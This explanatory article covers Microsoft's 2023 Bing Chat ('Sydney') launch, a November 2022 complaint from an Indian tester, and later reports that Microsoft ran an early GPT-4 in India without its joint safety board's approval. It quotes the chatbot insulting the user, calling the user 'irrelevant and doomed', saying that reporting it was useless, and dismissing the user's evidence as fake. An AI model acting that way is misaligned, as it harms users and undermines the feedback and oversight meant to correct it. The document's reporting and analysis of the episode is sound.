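# Microsoft's 2023 Bing Chat launch and the earlier complaints from test users in India

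## What was Bing Chat, and how was it built?

Bing Chat was a chatbot inside Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft opened it to a limited public on 7 February 2023 and later renamed it Copilot. Users typed questions in ordinary language, and it answered in full sentences with links to web pages. Microsoft's internal code name for it was Sydney, which also appeared in its replies. Within days of the launch, journalists and students were publishing conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It then emerged that a user in India had complained of similar replies on a Microsoft forum in November 2022. A common reading is that Microsoft discounted this warning because it was in a hurry to respond to ChatGPT, which its partner OpenAI had released a week after the complaint. Judging that reading requires some knowledge of who made which part of Bing Chat and how the system turned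 a message into a reply.

### The partnership with OpenAI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco. Microsoft (2019) announced that OpenAI would move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing platform, that the two companies would build supercomputing technology there together, and that Microsoft would become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for bringing new AI technologies to market. OpenAI (2019) explained that developing increasingly powerful systems takes a lot of capital, and that the obvious way to raise it is to build a product, but that this "would mean changing our focus". So it preferred to license its technology to a company that already sold software.

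OpenAI trained the models and Microsoft built products on them. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, to Microsoft for use in its products and services (OpenAI, 2020). The applications that followed included GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers. Microsoft invested again in 2021, and on 23 January 2023, two weeks before the Bing launch, OpenAI (2023) announced that Microsoft would invest several billion dollars more over several years. Microsoft (2023) said it would deploy OpenAI's models across its consumer and enterprise products, and that each company could commercialise the resulting technology independently.

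By then OpenAI had gone into products after all. It had been selling developers access to its models since June 2020, and ChatGPT had made it known to the general public. Bing Chat and ChatGPT were therefore separate products from separate companies, each with an OpenAI model inside, and they competed for some of the same users even though Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer. (The tie has loosened since. Under an agreement of April 2026, Microsoft (2026) remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, but OpenAI can now serve its customers through any cloud provider.)

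### From a message to a reply

Microsoft built the chat feature for questions that are hard to answer with a list of links. At the launch, Microsoft (2023) said people make 10 billion searches a day worldwide and estimated that half go unanswered. One of its sample questions was whether a particular IKEA loveseat would fit into a 2019 Honda Odyssey. No single web page is likely to answer that, so someone has to find the measurements of both the loveseat and the car and compare them.

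In Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document about the product's safeguards, the company lists what its software sent to the language model each time a user wrote something:

- the prompt, meaning the message that the user had just typed;
- the recent conversation, including the chatbot's own earlier replies;
- the metaprompt, Microsoft's word for the hidden instructions that it placed before each conversation to guide the model;
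- text from the top web search results.

The same document uses a sample question to show how the parts work. A user planning an anniversary trip in September asks which places are within a three-hour flight of London Heathrow.

Bing Chat's first step was to search. In *Building the New Bing*, a Microsoft blog post from the weeks after the launch, Jordi Ribas, the corporate vice president in charge of search, describes a component he calls the Bing Orchestrator. It used the language model and Bing together to produce a series of internal search queries, which the user did not type. For the anniversary trip, one such query might be "travel destinations near London Heathrow airport", Microsoft's own example of a web search on the subject. Bing ran the queries and returned pages from its index.

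The software then sent the model the text of the top results, along with the user's question, the metaprompt and the conversation so far. A metaprompt consists of ordinary sentences. Microsoft gives "communicate in the user's language of choice" as a line it might include, and another instruction was to rely on the search results. The model used all this to generate a reply, one word or piece of a word at a time. In Microsoft's sample, the reply congratulates the couple, offers Bilbao, Copenhagen, Reykjavik and Stockholm as weekend trips, adds Krakow, Florence and Lisbon as good places for September, and suggests checking direct flights from Heathrow. Numbered references link these suggestions to web pages. When useful, the system also attached one of Bing's ready-made panels, such as a weather forecast.

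Microsoft used separate programs, called classifiers, to sort text into categories and flag harmful content in users' messages and the model's output. When they flagged something, the system could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search.

Microsoft calls supplying the model with search results "grounding". A language model's training data stops at some date, so without fresh pages the model has no information about last week's news. Grounding made accurate answers more likely but did not guarantee them. Microsoft acknowledged that a reply could contain statements found in none of its sources, and the company's early evaluations suggested that this happened more with calculations, company earnings, exact dates and prices. Ribas wrote that his team planned to send the model four times as much search text to improve accuracy.

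If the user then asked "Which of those is the warmest?", the model could not answer from that question alone. It kept no memory of its first reply, so the software had to send the earlier exchange again with the new question. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a short notice to early users, defines a "turn" as one user question plus one reply from Bing. With each turn, the conversation took up more of the model's input, up to whatever Microsoft counted as "recent", while the metaprompt stayed the same. Clicking a broom icon cleared the conversation and started a new one.

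A language model receives all of this as a single run of text. Training makes the model likely to follow the metaprompt, but no internal mechanism forces it to. A sentence in a user's message or on a web page can also work as an instruction if it reads like one. The chatbot's earlier replies also influence the next one, because the model generates a continuation that fits everything before it.

### The model underneath

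A large language model starts out as a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set more or less at random. Developers train it on a very large collection of text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training software then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually comes next. If that probability was 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6; if it was 0.9, the penalty is only about 0.1. An algorithm shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous number of passages. The model can predict recipes, court judgments and forum arguments well only if its parameters come to capture grammar, many facts, and how each kind of text tends to continue. The result is a program that continues text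 plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a question could be a polite answer, a rude one, or a list of further questions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, narrows that range. People compare several of the model's answers to the same message and mark which they prefer. If a user says the model has made a mistake, one answer might check the point and apologise while another scolds the user, and most raters would choose the apology. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because training for the rating alone can produce odd text that happens to score well. OpenAI used RLHF in making ChatGPT. The method changes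 which replies are likely without deleting what the model picked up from its original text, and its effect is least certain in conversations unlike those the raters judged.

Two products can run the same model and still behave differently. Each company can train its copy further, and each writes its own metaprompt, where a few sentences can make one chatbot terse and another chatty. Bing Chat added web pages to the input, which ChatGPT did not do when it first appeared. Products also differ in their filters and their limits on conversation length. Good results from testing a model on its own therefore don't show how a product built on it will behave. You also can't tell from a product's name which model it runs, because a company can replace the model and keep the name. Microsoft did this with Sydney, which is one reason the complaints from India are hard to interpret.

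### Prometheus and GPT-4

Microsoft called the whole system Prometheus, but used the name loosely. In its launch post, Microsoft described Prometheus as a "collection of capabilities and techniques" for working with OpenAI's model, whereas Ribas called it an AI model that combined Bing's index and ranking with OpenAI's GPT models. Under both descriptions, OpenAI supplied the language model and Microsoft supplied the search technology.

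For the first five weeks, Microsoft did not say which model Bing Chat used. Its launch post described only a "next-generation" OpenAI model, more powerful than ChatGPT and "customized specifically for search". On 14 March 2023 OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, the successor to the GPT-3.5 models behind ChatGPT. Neowin reported that Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi confirmed the same day that Bing was running on GPT-4. GeekWire noted that people had largely assumed this, and quoted Mehdi's statement that anyone who had used the preview in those five weeks had already tried "an early version" of GPT-4. That version may have differed from the one OpenAI released to its own users in March, which matters for any comparison with ChatGPT. Microsoft also did not explain in the launch post what "customized" meant. It could mean further training of the model itself, or only the search queries, metaprompt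 and filters around it.

Microsoft had been working with GPT-4 for some months by the time of the launch. Ribas wrote that OpenAI shared its next model in the summer of 2022, which prompted his team to explore how to build it into Bing. According to the safeguards document, Microsoft began exploratory analyses of GPT-4 late that summer. Both accounts put the start of the work before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT's success cannot have given Microsoft the idea, though it may have affected how fast the company moved and how it weighed the risks.

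Microsoft released Bing Chat in stages. In the limited preview, people could try sample queries on Bing's home page and join a waitlist for full access, which required a Microsoft account. Microsoft said it would extend the preview to millions of people within weeks.

### Dates

The Sydney code name is older than this work on GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesperson told the journalist Louise Matsakis that the company began testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020 (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). Fortune (2023) gives the date of the forum complaint. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* gives the date of the first limits on conversation length, which were five turns per session and 50 per day.

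| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Microsoft begins trials of a chat feature on older models in India |
| Late summer 2022 | Microsoft begins its analyses of GPT-4 |
| 23 November 2022 | A user in India complains about the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches Bing Chat in limited preview |
| 17 February 2023 | Microsoft limits the number of turns |

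## What did test users in India report in late 2022?

By November 2022 Microsoft had been testing Sydney on some Bing users for about two years, and hardly anyone outside the company had noticed. Warren's *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years* (2023), published in The Verge, is the fullest history of these tests. Microsoft began adding basic chatbots to Bing in 2017, at first with separate bots for individual websites. These bots used machine reading comprehension, a technique for finding the answer to a question in a given passage. The company then moved towards a single bot, Sydney, that would answer general questions.

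From late 2020, Sydney answered some users in a chat window with a blue orb and a notice labelling it "experimental". Users in India and China found it in the first half of 2021, and late that year others noticed that it called itself Sydney. People familiar with the early work told Warren that it had "far less personality" until late 2022. Microsoft had OpenAI's new model by then, so the change in manner may reflect a change of model, but this doesn't establish whether the trial in India was running GPT-4 by November. Either way, the two uneventful years are little evidence of how the chatbot behaved at the end of 2022.

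Microsoft's official statements name only India as a test country, but many accounts add Indonesia. The best evidence for Indonesia is a February 2023 Twitter reply from Mikhail Parakhin, who then ran Microsoft's advertising and web services. When someone asked him which markets had had Sydney, he answered "Mostly India and Indonesia". The pseudonymous writer Gwern copied the exchange into a comment under *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Parakhin was in a position to know, so a trial in Indonesia very probably took place. But he gave no dates or numbers for it, and no press account traces a complaint to an Indonesian user.

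### The complaint of 23 November

On 23 November 2022, a user in India under the account name Deepa Gupta started a thread on Microsoft's public support forum titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". As Mollman (2023) recounts in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Gupta wrote that the chatbot "became rude" after Gupta told it that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was the better AI.

The account of that opening comes from Gupta. gHacks' *Microsoft knew that AI would go crazy months ago* (2023) reports that the part of the conversation that later circulated starts a little further on, when Gupta asks to speak to the chatbot's creator about its behaviour. The chatbot replied that Gupta was "desperate or delusional" and that its creator was busy trying to "stop and expose Sophia" and save the world. The conversation had moved from a remark about a rival product to a story about a secret struggle,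 which the chatbot kept returning to.

Gupta then threatened to report the chatbot, which called this "a useless action". It said no one would listen to or believe the complaint, and that Gupta was alone, powerless, "irrelevant and doomed". According to Mollman, when Gupta brought up sharing screenshots, the chatbot called that futile too and suggested that Gupta was "delusional or paranoid".

The chatbot called itself "perfect and superior" and said it did not learn or change from feedback. The programmer Simon Willison picked out this passage in a short blog post with the same title as the thread, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023). The claim about feedback was half true. A model's parameters don't change while it is chatting, so a user's complaint can alter its behaviour only if someone at the company reads it and acts on it.

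Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023), by the site's editor Daniel Rubino, notes that Gupta also grew more aggressive as the conversation went on, swearing at the chatbot and threatening to expose it. The model's input included the earlier exchange, so its later replies continued a quarrel to which both sides had contributed.

Still, if Gupta's description is right, the swearing did not start the quarrel. The rudeness followed a comparison with another robot, and some of the worst replies answered requests to speak to whoever was responsible, file a report or give feedback, which any dissatisfied customer might make. Nobody who described the thread mentioned an attempt to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions or get around its filters.

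The thread also contains a dispute about Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in late October 2022, taking over as chief executive. In an exchange dated 5 December, the chatbot insisted that his predecessor, Parag Agrawal, still had the job, and when the user objected, it accused the user of spreading disinformation. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* (2023) describes this exchange without naming the user. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird and launched it* (2023) attributes the dispute to Gupta and reports that the user offered one of Musk's own tweets about the takeover as evidence. The chatbot replied that the tweet had been made with a fake-tweet tool and did not exist on Musk's official account.

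The Decoder suggests out-of-date training data as the cause, which is plausible for the original mistake. A web search should have corrected it, but the published excerpts don't show whether the trial version ran one. Old data is a weaker explanation for the rest of the exchange, in which the chatbot made claims about what was on Musk's account, apparently without checking it, and treated the user's evidence as a forgery. This differed from an ordinary factual error and was closer to the chatbot's response when Gupta threatened to report it, because both times it attacked the person who objected.

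### Other users, and the reply from support

Further down the thread, a second user, who claimed to have had access from the second week of December to the first week of January, described similar trouble. This user posted a reply in which the chatbot contrasted its own virtues with the user's faults in a series of short sentences. The Decoder quotes the last one as "You are human, and I am bot." Matsakis quotes a post saying that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely", which may or may not come from the same person. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* (2023) reports that other users reposted the smiling emoji that ended many of the chatbot's replies.

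The press accounts document complaints from at least two people, perhaps a handful, all in one thread. A user who described access ending in the first week of January must have written that in January or later, possibly after the public launch on 7 February. Only the original post and the exchange of 5 December clearly predate the launch, and according to The Decoder, both came from Gupta.

The public complaints are too few to estimate how often the chatbot turned hostile. Microsoft did not say how many people were in the trial, and a public forum would not show complaints that users sent elsewhere or never sent. But one genuine transcript is enough to show that the chatbot could turn hostile after a mild remark from a user.

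Matsakis reports that a customer service representative replied to Gupta's post, writing that she was "not quite sure" she understood it and asking whether it was about Bing. Neither Matsakis nor anyone else who described the thread mentions a later reply from the chatbot's engineers, or any sign that the representative passed the complaint on to them. The representative's confusion is understandable, since Microsoft had not publicised the trial and a support worker had no particular reason to know the name "Sydney".

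A member of the Bing team would easily have recognised what the same title referred to, even with the name misspelt. They could have learned from the original post that the chatbot insulted a tester after little provocation, got worse when the tester threatened to complain, and told the tester that complaining was pointless. This would have justified retrieving the record of the conversation and searching for others like it. The post did not show how common the problem was, how long a conversation had to run before it appeared, or whether the version being prepared for launch would do the same.

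It is unclear whether anyone on the team read the forum post. Digital Trends treats Gupta's requests to give feedback and report the chatbot as some evidence that Microsoft knew about the problem. That evidence is weak, because Gupta typed the requests to the chatbot, and a person would have seen them only by later reading the conversation logs. The forum post is better evidence because it was on Microsoft's own website, where employees could find it. The Decoder concludes that the company "was aware" of the chatbot's flaws, but the thread alone shows only that Microsoft had received the information, not that it got any further than a puzzled support worker.

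Matsakis thinks Parakhin and other executives can be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but should have known from earlier cases that chatbots tend to go wrong, especially when users provoke them. In 2016, Microsoft took its own Twitter chatbot, Tay, offline after less than 24 hours because it was producing racist and sexist messages. By her reasoning, Microsoft had reason to look for hostile behaviour whether or not anyone in India complained.

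### How the thread came to light

The thread attracted no wider attention for three months. By mid-February 2023, news outlets were reporting hostile replies from the public version of Bing Chat. On 20 February, Ben Schmidt, vice president of information design at Nomic, a company that makes maps of large data sets, posted a link to the thread on Mastodon. He wrote that it seemed to describe "the same issues" the public had just discovered, and that the chatbot appeared to have been in use in India and Indonesia before the United States. Willison linked to it the same day.

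On 21 February a Twitter user shared the thread, claiming that Microsoft had rolled out the chatbot in India four months earlier. Windows Central repeated the figure in its headline, although the thread was only three months old. The same morning someone on Twitter sent a tip to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of current AI. He first assumed it was a hoax, then traced it through Mastodon to the page on Microsoft's site. Marcus's post *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (2023) places the complaint alongside a timeline of Microsoft's public commitments to responsible AI, including an essay by its president, Brad Smith, five days before the launch. A reader replied with a link to a 2021 thread on the same forum that already discussed a Bing chatbot named Sydney.

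Marcus's first suspicion was reasonable, and nobody has fully ruled out that the conversation was invented or altered. Mollman acknowledged that Fortune could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic, and Al-Sibai could not verify the transcripts either. The journalists worked from the thread and quote no interview with Gupta, whom Mollman calls "he" and Matsakis calls "she".

The dates are the best evidence that the replies are real. Jacob Roach of Digital Trends checked the page's history and found that, although the thread was last updated on 21 February, no one had edited the original question or the replies since they were posted. If so, Gupta's text existed before the public had seen the new Bing. A hoaxer in November would have had to imitate the chatbot's repetitive sentence patterns and grandiose tone months before journalists began publishing examples. The name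 "Sydney" is weaker evidence because it had already come up in public in 2021. Microsoft could presumably have checked its own records of the trial, and it did not call the conversation a fake.

Together, this evidence makes it very likely that the chatbot wrote the quoted replies. It is less certain that the thread contains the whole conversation, because a user chooses what to paste. In an update of 14 July 2025, Willison noted that the forum had gone offline but that an archived copy of the thread remained. As a result, nobody can now repeat Roach's check on the live page.

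### What Microsoft said about the tests

Microsoft answered several reporters with almost the same statement. In the version sent to Futurism, Digital Trends and Bloomberg, a spokesperson described Sydney as "an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing "more than a year ago". In the version given to The Verge, Caitlin Roulston, a director of communications, said the testing had begun "in India in late 2020". Both versions said that "insights" from the tests had "helped to inform" the new Bing preview. When Fortune asked about Gupta's conversation, Microsoft did not comment on it and pointed to a blog post by Ribas.

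These statements confirm that the trials took place and roughly when they began, but not which model the chatbot was running in November 2022. Microsoft did not say that Gupta had been talking to an obsolete system, though "earlier models" could suggest it. It also did not explain what the insights were. If they included complaints like Gupta's, people working on the new Bing knew about the hostile replies before the launch. But the insights could equally have been about the accuracy of answers or the kinds of questions people asked.

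Parakhin had given a much more definite account on Sunday 19 February, the day before Schmidt's post. He tweeted that the bad behaviour was "a genuine surprise". He wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and that his team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and what Microsoft calls responsible AI issues. Matsakis reports that he later acknowledged the team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

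In his correction, Parakhin did not dispute that the complaints were real, and his wording implies that his team had some process for analysing feedback from the trials, which had failed to pick them up. But he was an executive describing his own team while the company was under criticism, and missing a warning is less damaging than reading it and going ahead. Rubino wrote in Windows Central that Microsoft must have been either ignorant of its chatbot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it, and Parakhin's account amounts to saying it was ignorant.

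However, a Bloomberg report from the same month opens with the claim that Microsoft "has spent months tuning Bing chatbot models" to fix aggressive or disturbing responses, some dating back to November and posted on the company's forum. If this means that engineers saw those complaints in 2022 and began working on them, then either Parakhin was wrong about the feedback or someone else at Microsoft had it and he did not. The report would then also be the strongest evidence in the press coverage that Microsoft released Bing Chat knowing about this fault.

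Bloomberg's report does not attribute the claim about months of tuning to anyone, though. The only Microsoft source it quotes on the earlier version is the spokesperson's emailed statement, which includes the line "We continue to tune our techniques". Bloomberg may have had other sources it did not mention, or it may have combined that line with the date of Gupta's post. In the second case, the "months" would be the age of the complaints, not the length of any effort to address them. Engineers could also have spent the winter reducing offensive output in general, as the developers of any chatbot would, without having seen the thread.

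## Which model was tested in India, and had anyone approved it?

Microsoft did not make clear in its February 2023 statements which model the chatbot in India was running when Deepa Gupta complained about it. Between 2024 and 2026, former OpenAI staff and journalists who had interviewed people at OpenAI said that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the approval of a joint Microsoft-OpenAI safety board. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but later conceded that it had used GPT-4. It is less certain that GPT-4 wrote the replies in Gupta's thread, because older versions of Sydney had been answering people in India since late 2020.

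### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, meant to review the most capable models before release. The fullest official description of it is a few paragraphs in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, which Microsoft (2023) prepared for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft writes that the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any regulation required them, because they expected to need a thorough review "focused on AI safety and alignment". Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

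The companies agreed on "capability thresholds" for new models. If a model crossed one, the board was to review it before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which covers building the model into a product such as Bing. Microsoft does not list the thresholds, so outsiders can't check whether a particular model crossed one. GPT-4 evidently did, since Microsoft names it among the models that went through the process.

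For each review, staff at both companies documented which risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. These documents could include results from red-teaming and outside evaluations. The review also covered "model capability discovery", which means finding out what a new model can do. Developers train a model to predict text, and learn only by testing it whether it can also, for example, write working malware. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product, with its filters and other safeguards in place. Under these rules, GPT-4 needed to pass a joint check on the model and a Microsoft check on Bing Chat before the public could use it.

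Microsoft dated the document 26 October 2023, eleven months after the complaint, and said it was still refining the process. The rules of autumn 2022 may have been looser or less clear. Someone at Microsoft might also have thought the India test fell outside them, because Sydney had been running there for two years and putting a new model behind an existing chat window would not have looked like a launch. Still, members of the public were chatting with an unreleased model, which is a deployment in the ordinary sense of the word. None of the published accounts gives Microsoft's reason for going ahead.

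Microsoft also does not explain in the document who sat on the board, how they reached decisions, whether they could stop a release, or what happened if they refused approval. The document mentions another committee, Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, where senior leaders "confront difficult questions" under Brad Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. A serious dispute about a launch might have gone to this council.

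Journalists report that the safety board approved some proposed changes to GPT-4 and not others, and that people at OpenAI argued about whether a later model needed its review. So staff treated the board's approval as something they were supposed to get. But the board could only judge what the companies brought to it, and if the accounts of the India test are right, Microsoft could run a model on live users without asking. The board's authority seems to have rested on the companies' agreement, with no known means of enforcing it.

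OpenAI's board of directors was separate from the safety board. The directors governed OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, while the safety board was responsible for reviewing individual models. News reports often call both "the board", which has made the story harder to follow.

### The claims of 2024 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without the safety board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The allegation became public on 4 June 2024, when eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, which Kokotajlo helped organise, complaining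 that confidentiality agreements kept them from warning about risks.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) was unimpressed. It pointed out that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, and that he had attributed it to what "some employees believed". It attributed the lack of detail to the signatories' agreements with OpenAI, which forbade them to say more. On the evidence available that day, a reader had good reason to side with Microsoft, because Kokotajlo was passing on what colleagues thought, while Microsoft had run the test and could look up which model it had used.

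In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal published *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, an excerpt from a forthcoming book by its reporter Keach Hagey. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the excerpt is based on insider accounts. Hagey reported as fact what had previously been reported as a rumour among staff, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* says that, in Hagey's account, an employee told one of OpenAI's directors about the test after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it.

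An April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, identified the director in this scene as Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the passage in *OpenAI #16*. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released a model there "without completing a required safety review". Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, told the magazine, "It just was kind of completely ignored".

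Hilton's "it" in the quoted passage could mean that Microsoft ignored the review requirement, or that OpenAI ignored the breach once people there knew of it. The employee's question fits the second reading a little better. If staff already had a name for the incident, it was common knowledge in at least part of the company, but a director was learning of it in passing.

Accounts differ on what part OpenAI's leadership played. In *OpenAI #12*, an earlier post on Hagey's article, Mowshowitz writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), a summary of the New Yorker investigation by the Indian outlet Madhyamam, gives nearly the opposite account, in which OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. The summaries by Windows Central and DeepLearning.AI attribute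 the test to Microsoft and mention no permission from Altman. By "allowed", Mowshowitz may mean only that Altman didn't stop the test. The missing approval is therefore better evidence about Microsoft's conduct than about OpenAI's, and the complaint against Altman is mainly about what he did afterwards.

### Microsoft's denial and its reversal

Shaw's denial was consistent with Microsoft's earlier public statements. When the company confirmed in March 2023 that Bing ran on GPT-4, it was referring only to the public preview. Microsoft had described the models used in the trials before the preview only as "earlier models".

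Microsoft later reversed its denial. Madhyamam reports that after the New Yorker article came out, the company confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The outlet doesn't quote the confirmation or say who gave it, so its wording and date are uncertain. The denial still stood when Platformer wrote about it on 4 June 2024, so the reversal came between then and April 2026.

Microsoft's denial may date from early in that period, perhaps from a correction to the Times article. By March 2025 Hagey was reporting the use of GPT-4 in India as fact, and none of the three summaries of her article mentions a denial. If Microsoft had still been disputing the point, the Journal would normally have printed its side, and Windows Central, a site about Microsoft's products, would probably have mentioned it. A writer summarising the affair in 2026 could easily have mistaken an old correction for a response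 to the New Yorker.

If Shaw's denial was false, he was not necessarily lying. He was answering questions about a trial from about eighteen months earlier, and whoever he asked may not have known that the model had changed partway through. But a false denial would make Microsoft's other statements about the test less reliable. The spokesperson who described Sydney in February 2023 as a feature "based on earlier models" may have had the same incomplete information. The phrase could also have been true, since the trials did begin on older models, and an early copy of GPT-4 is an earlier model than the one in the preview.

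In February 2023, Matsakis criticised Microsoft in Semafor for not disclosing at the outset that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there, and said this conflicted with the company's own principle of transparency. The reversal strengthens that criticism, because people in the trial saw a notice that the chatbot was experimental but had no way of knowing they were using a model its developer had not yet released.

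### Was it GPT-4?

An early version of GPT-4 almost certainly answered some Bing users in India in 2022. The best evidence is Microsoft's confirmation, because the company could check its own records and had nothing obvious to gain by admitting that its spokesman had been wrong. Hagey reported the same thing from inside OpenAI. The timing also fits, because Microsoft had been working with GPT-4 since late that summer.

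The New Yorker passage describes the model as "an early version of ChatGPT", which can't be quite right, because ChatGPT was OpenAI's own product and the trial took place inside Bing. Farrow and Marantz probably used the name that readers would recognise. Taken literally, the phrase would fit the GPT-3.5 models behind ChatGPT at least as well as GPT-4, so the identification rests on Hagey and on Microsoft's concession.

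It is unknown how many users GPT-4 answered. Software companies commonly test a new component on a small share of traffic and leave the rest on the old one. If Microsoft did this in India, two users talking to "Sydney" in the same week might have been talking to different models, one to GPT-4 and the other to an older model.

### Did Microsoft skip the review?

There is good evidence for the weakest version of this claim, that Microsoft started the test before the safety board had approved it. Kokotajlo, Hagey and the New Yorker all reported it, Hilton spoke about the episode under his own name, and an employee was calling it "the breach" soon after it happened. Microsoft could rebut this by producing a dated approval, but no account describes it doing so.

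These sources are less independent than they appear, because all of them lead back to people at OpenAI, several of whom had fallen out with Altman or the company. Mowshowitz infers that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, was a main source for Hagey's article. The accounts could agree because former colleagues repeated one another's version of events. However, people who had quarrelled with Altman had little reason to invent a breach of the rules by Microsoft, and the part of the story that Microsoft originally called false turned out to be true.

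According to Madhyamam, Microsoft reversed its position only on which model was used, confirming that it was GPT-4. Madhyamam attributes the finding that the safety board was bypassed to the New Yorker. Citing the reversal as an admission that Microsoft broke the rules would therefore go too far.

The safety board almost certainly reviewed GPT-4 at some point, since Microsoft lists it among the models the board reviewed, though without a date. The New Yorker's phrase about not "completing" a review is also consistent with one that started before the test and finished later. The test in India most likely came before the approval, which came either before the launch on 7 February or only before OpenAI's own release in March. Microsoft may also have done its own checks before the trial, as its separate product review would require, but its account of preparing Bing Chat describes testing before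 the limited preview and doesn't mention India.

People disagree about how much the missing approval mattered. Mowshowitz calls it "not a trivial oversight", and argues that deploying Sydney plausibly had permanent effects on all future AIs because the experiment's results entered later models' training data. Developers do train models on text from the internet, which now includes a great deal about Sydney, but nearly all of that text dates from after the public launch. The India test on its own left one forum thread that hardly anyone read for three months, so the argument is stronger against the launch than against the unapproved trial.

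A review before the test would have made people at both companies write down what could go wrong with a model that was about to talk to the public, and might have given someone the job of watching for it. They might still not have thought of hostility towards users. Reviewers who focused on the model's capabilities could find that it was good at chemistry and still miss how it behaved in a long argument on Bing.

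### Did the complaint come from GPT-4?

The claim that the India test used GPT-4 has the least direct support of any allegation about the test, but it matters most for judging Gupta's warning. If GPT-4 produced the replies that Gupta posted on 23 November, Gupta was reporting a fault in an early form of the system that Microsoft launched eleven weeks later. If an older model produced them, engineers could more reasonably have expected the new model to behave differently.

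No one has published a log or a version number for the conversation, so the evidence that the model was GPT-4 is circumstantial. Microsoft had GPT-4 by then and was testing it in India that year. The change in Sydney's manner that Warren reported came at about the right time. The replies in the thread also closely resemble those that journalists got from the public preview, which Microsoft has confirmed was running GPT-4.

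The resemblance could have another cause. Microsoft used the same name and probably some of the same instructions for successive versions of Sydney, and a metaprompt or further training can give different models a similar manner. Older models can also be rude. But they had been answering people in India for about two years, and no one has found a public complaint like Gupta's from that period. This is only moderate evidence against an older model being responsible, because so few people noticed the trial.

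The main evidence that the complaint didn't come from GPT-4 is Microsoft's phrase "earlier models", and the reversal has weakened that evidence. Microsoft also never said that Gupta had been using an obsolete system, even when Fortune asked about the conversation. The complaint therefore probably came from an early GPT-4. This is much less certain than the finding that GPT-4 was used somewhere in the trial, and news reports that don't distinguish between the two overstate the evidence.

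### What Altman told OpenAI's directors

McCauley's conversation with the employee was one of several episodes involving the safety board that damaged the directors' trust in Altman. In another, in the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

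The statement about the enhancements was false, if Hagey's account is correct, and the directors could check it against the safety board's records. Over India, Altman is accused of leaving something out, which is harder to judge because a chief executive can't report everything and because it depends on what he knew at the time. Madhyamam states that Microsoft's move was not disclosed to OpenAI's leadership when it happened. If so, Altman may have learned of it late, but the New Yorker's wording, that he "had neglected to mention" it, implies that he knew by the time of the briefing, and it would be odd if he didn't when an ordinary employee did.

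Neither Mowshowitz nor Windows Central reports an answer from Altman about India specifically. The New Yorker reports that on a tense call after his dismissal, the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and people on the call recalled him saying, "I can't change my personality." He told the magazine that he didn't remember the remark.

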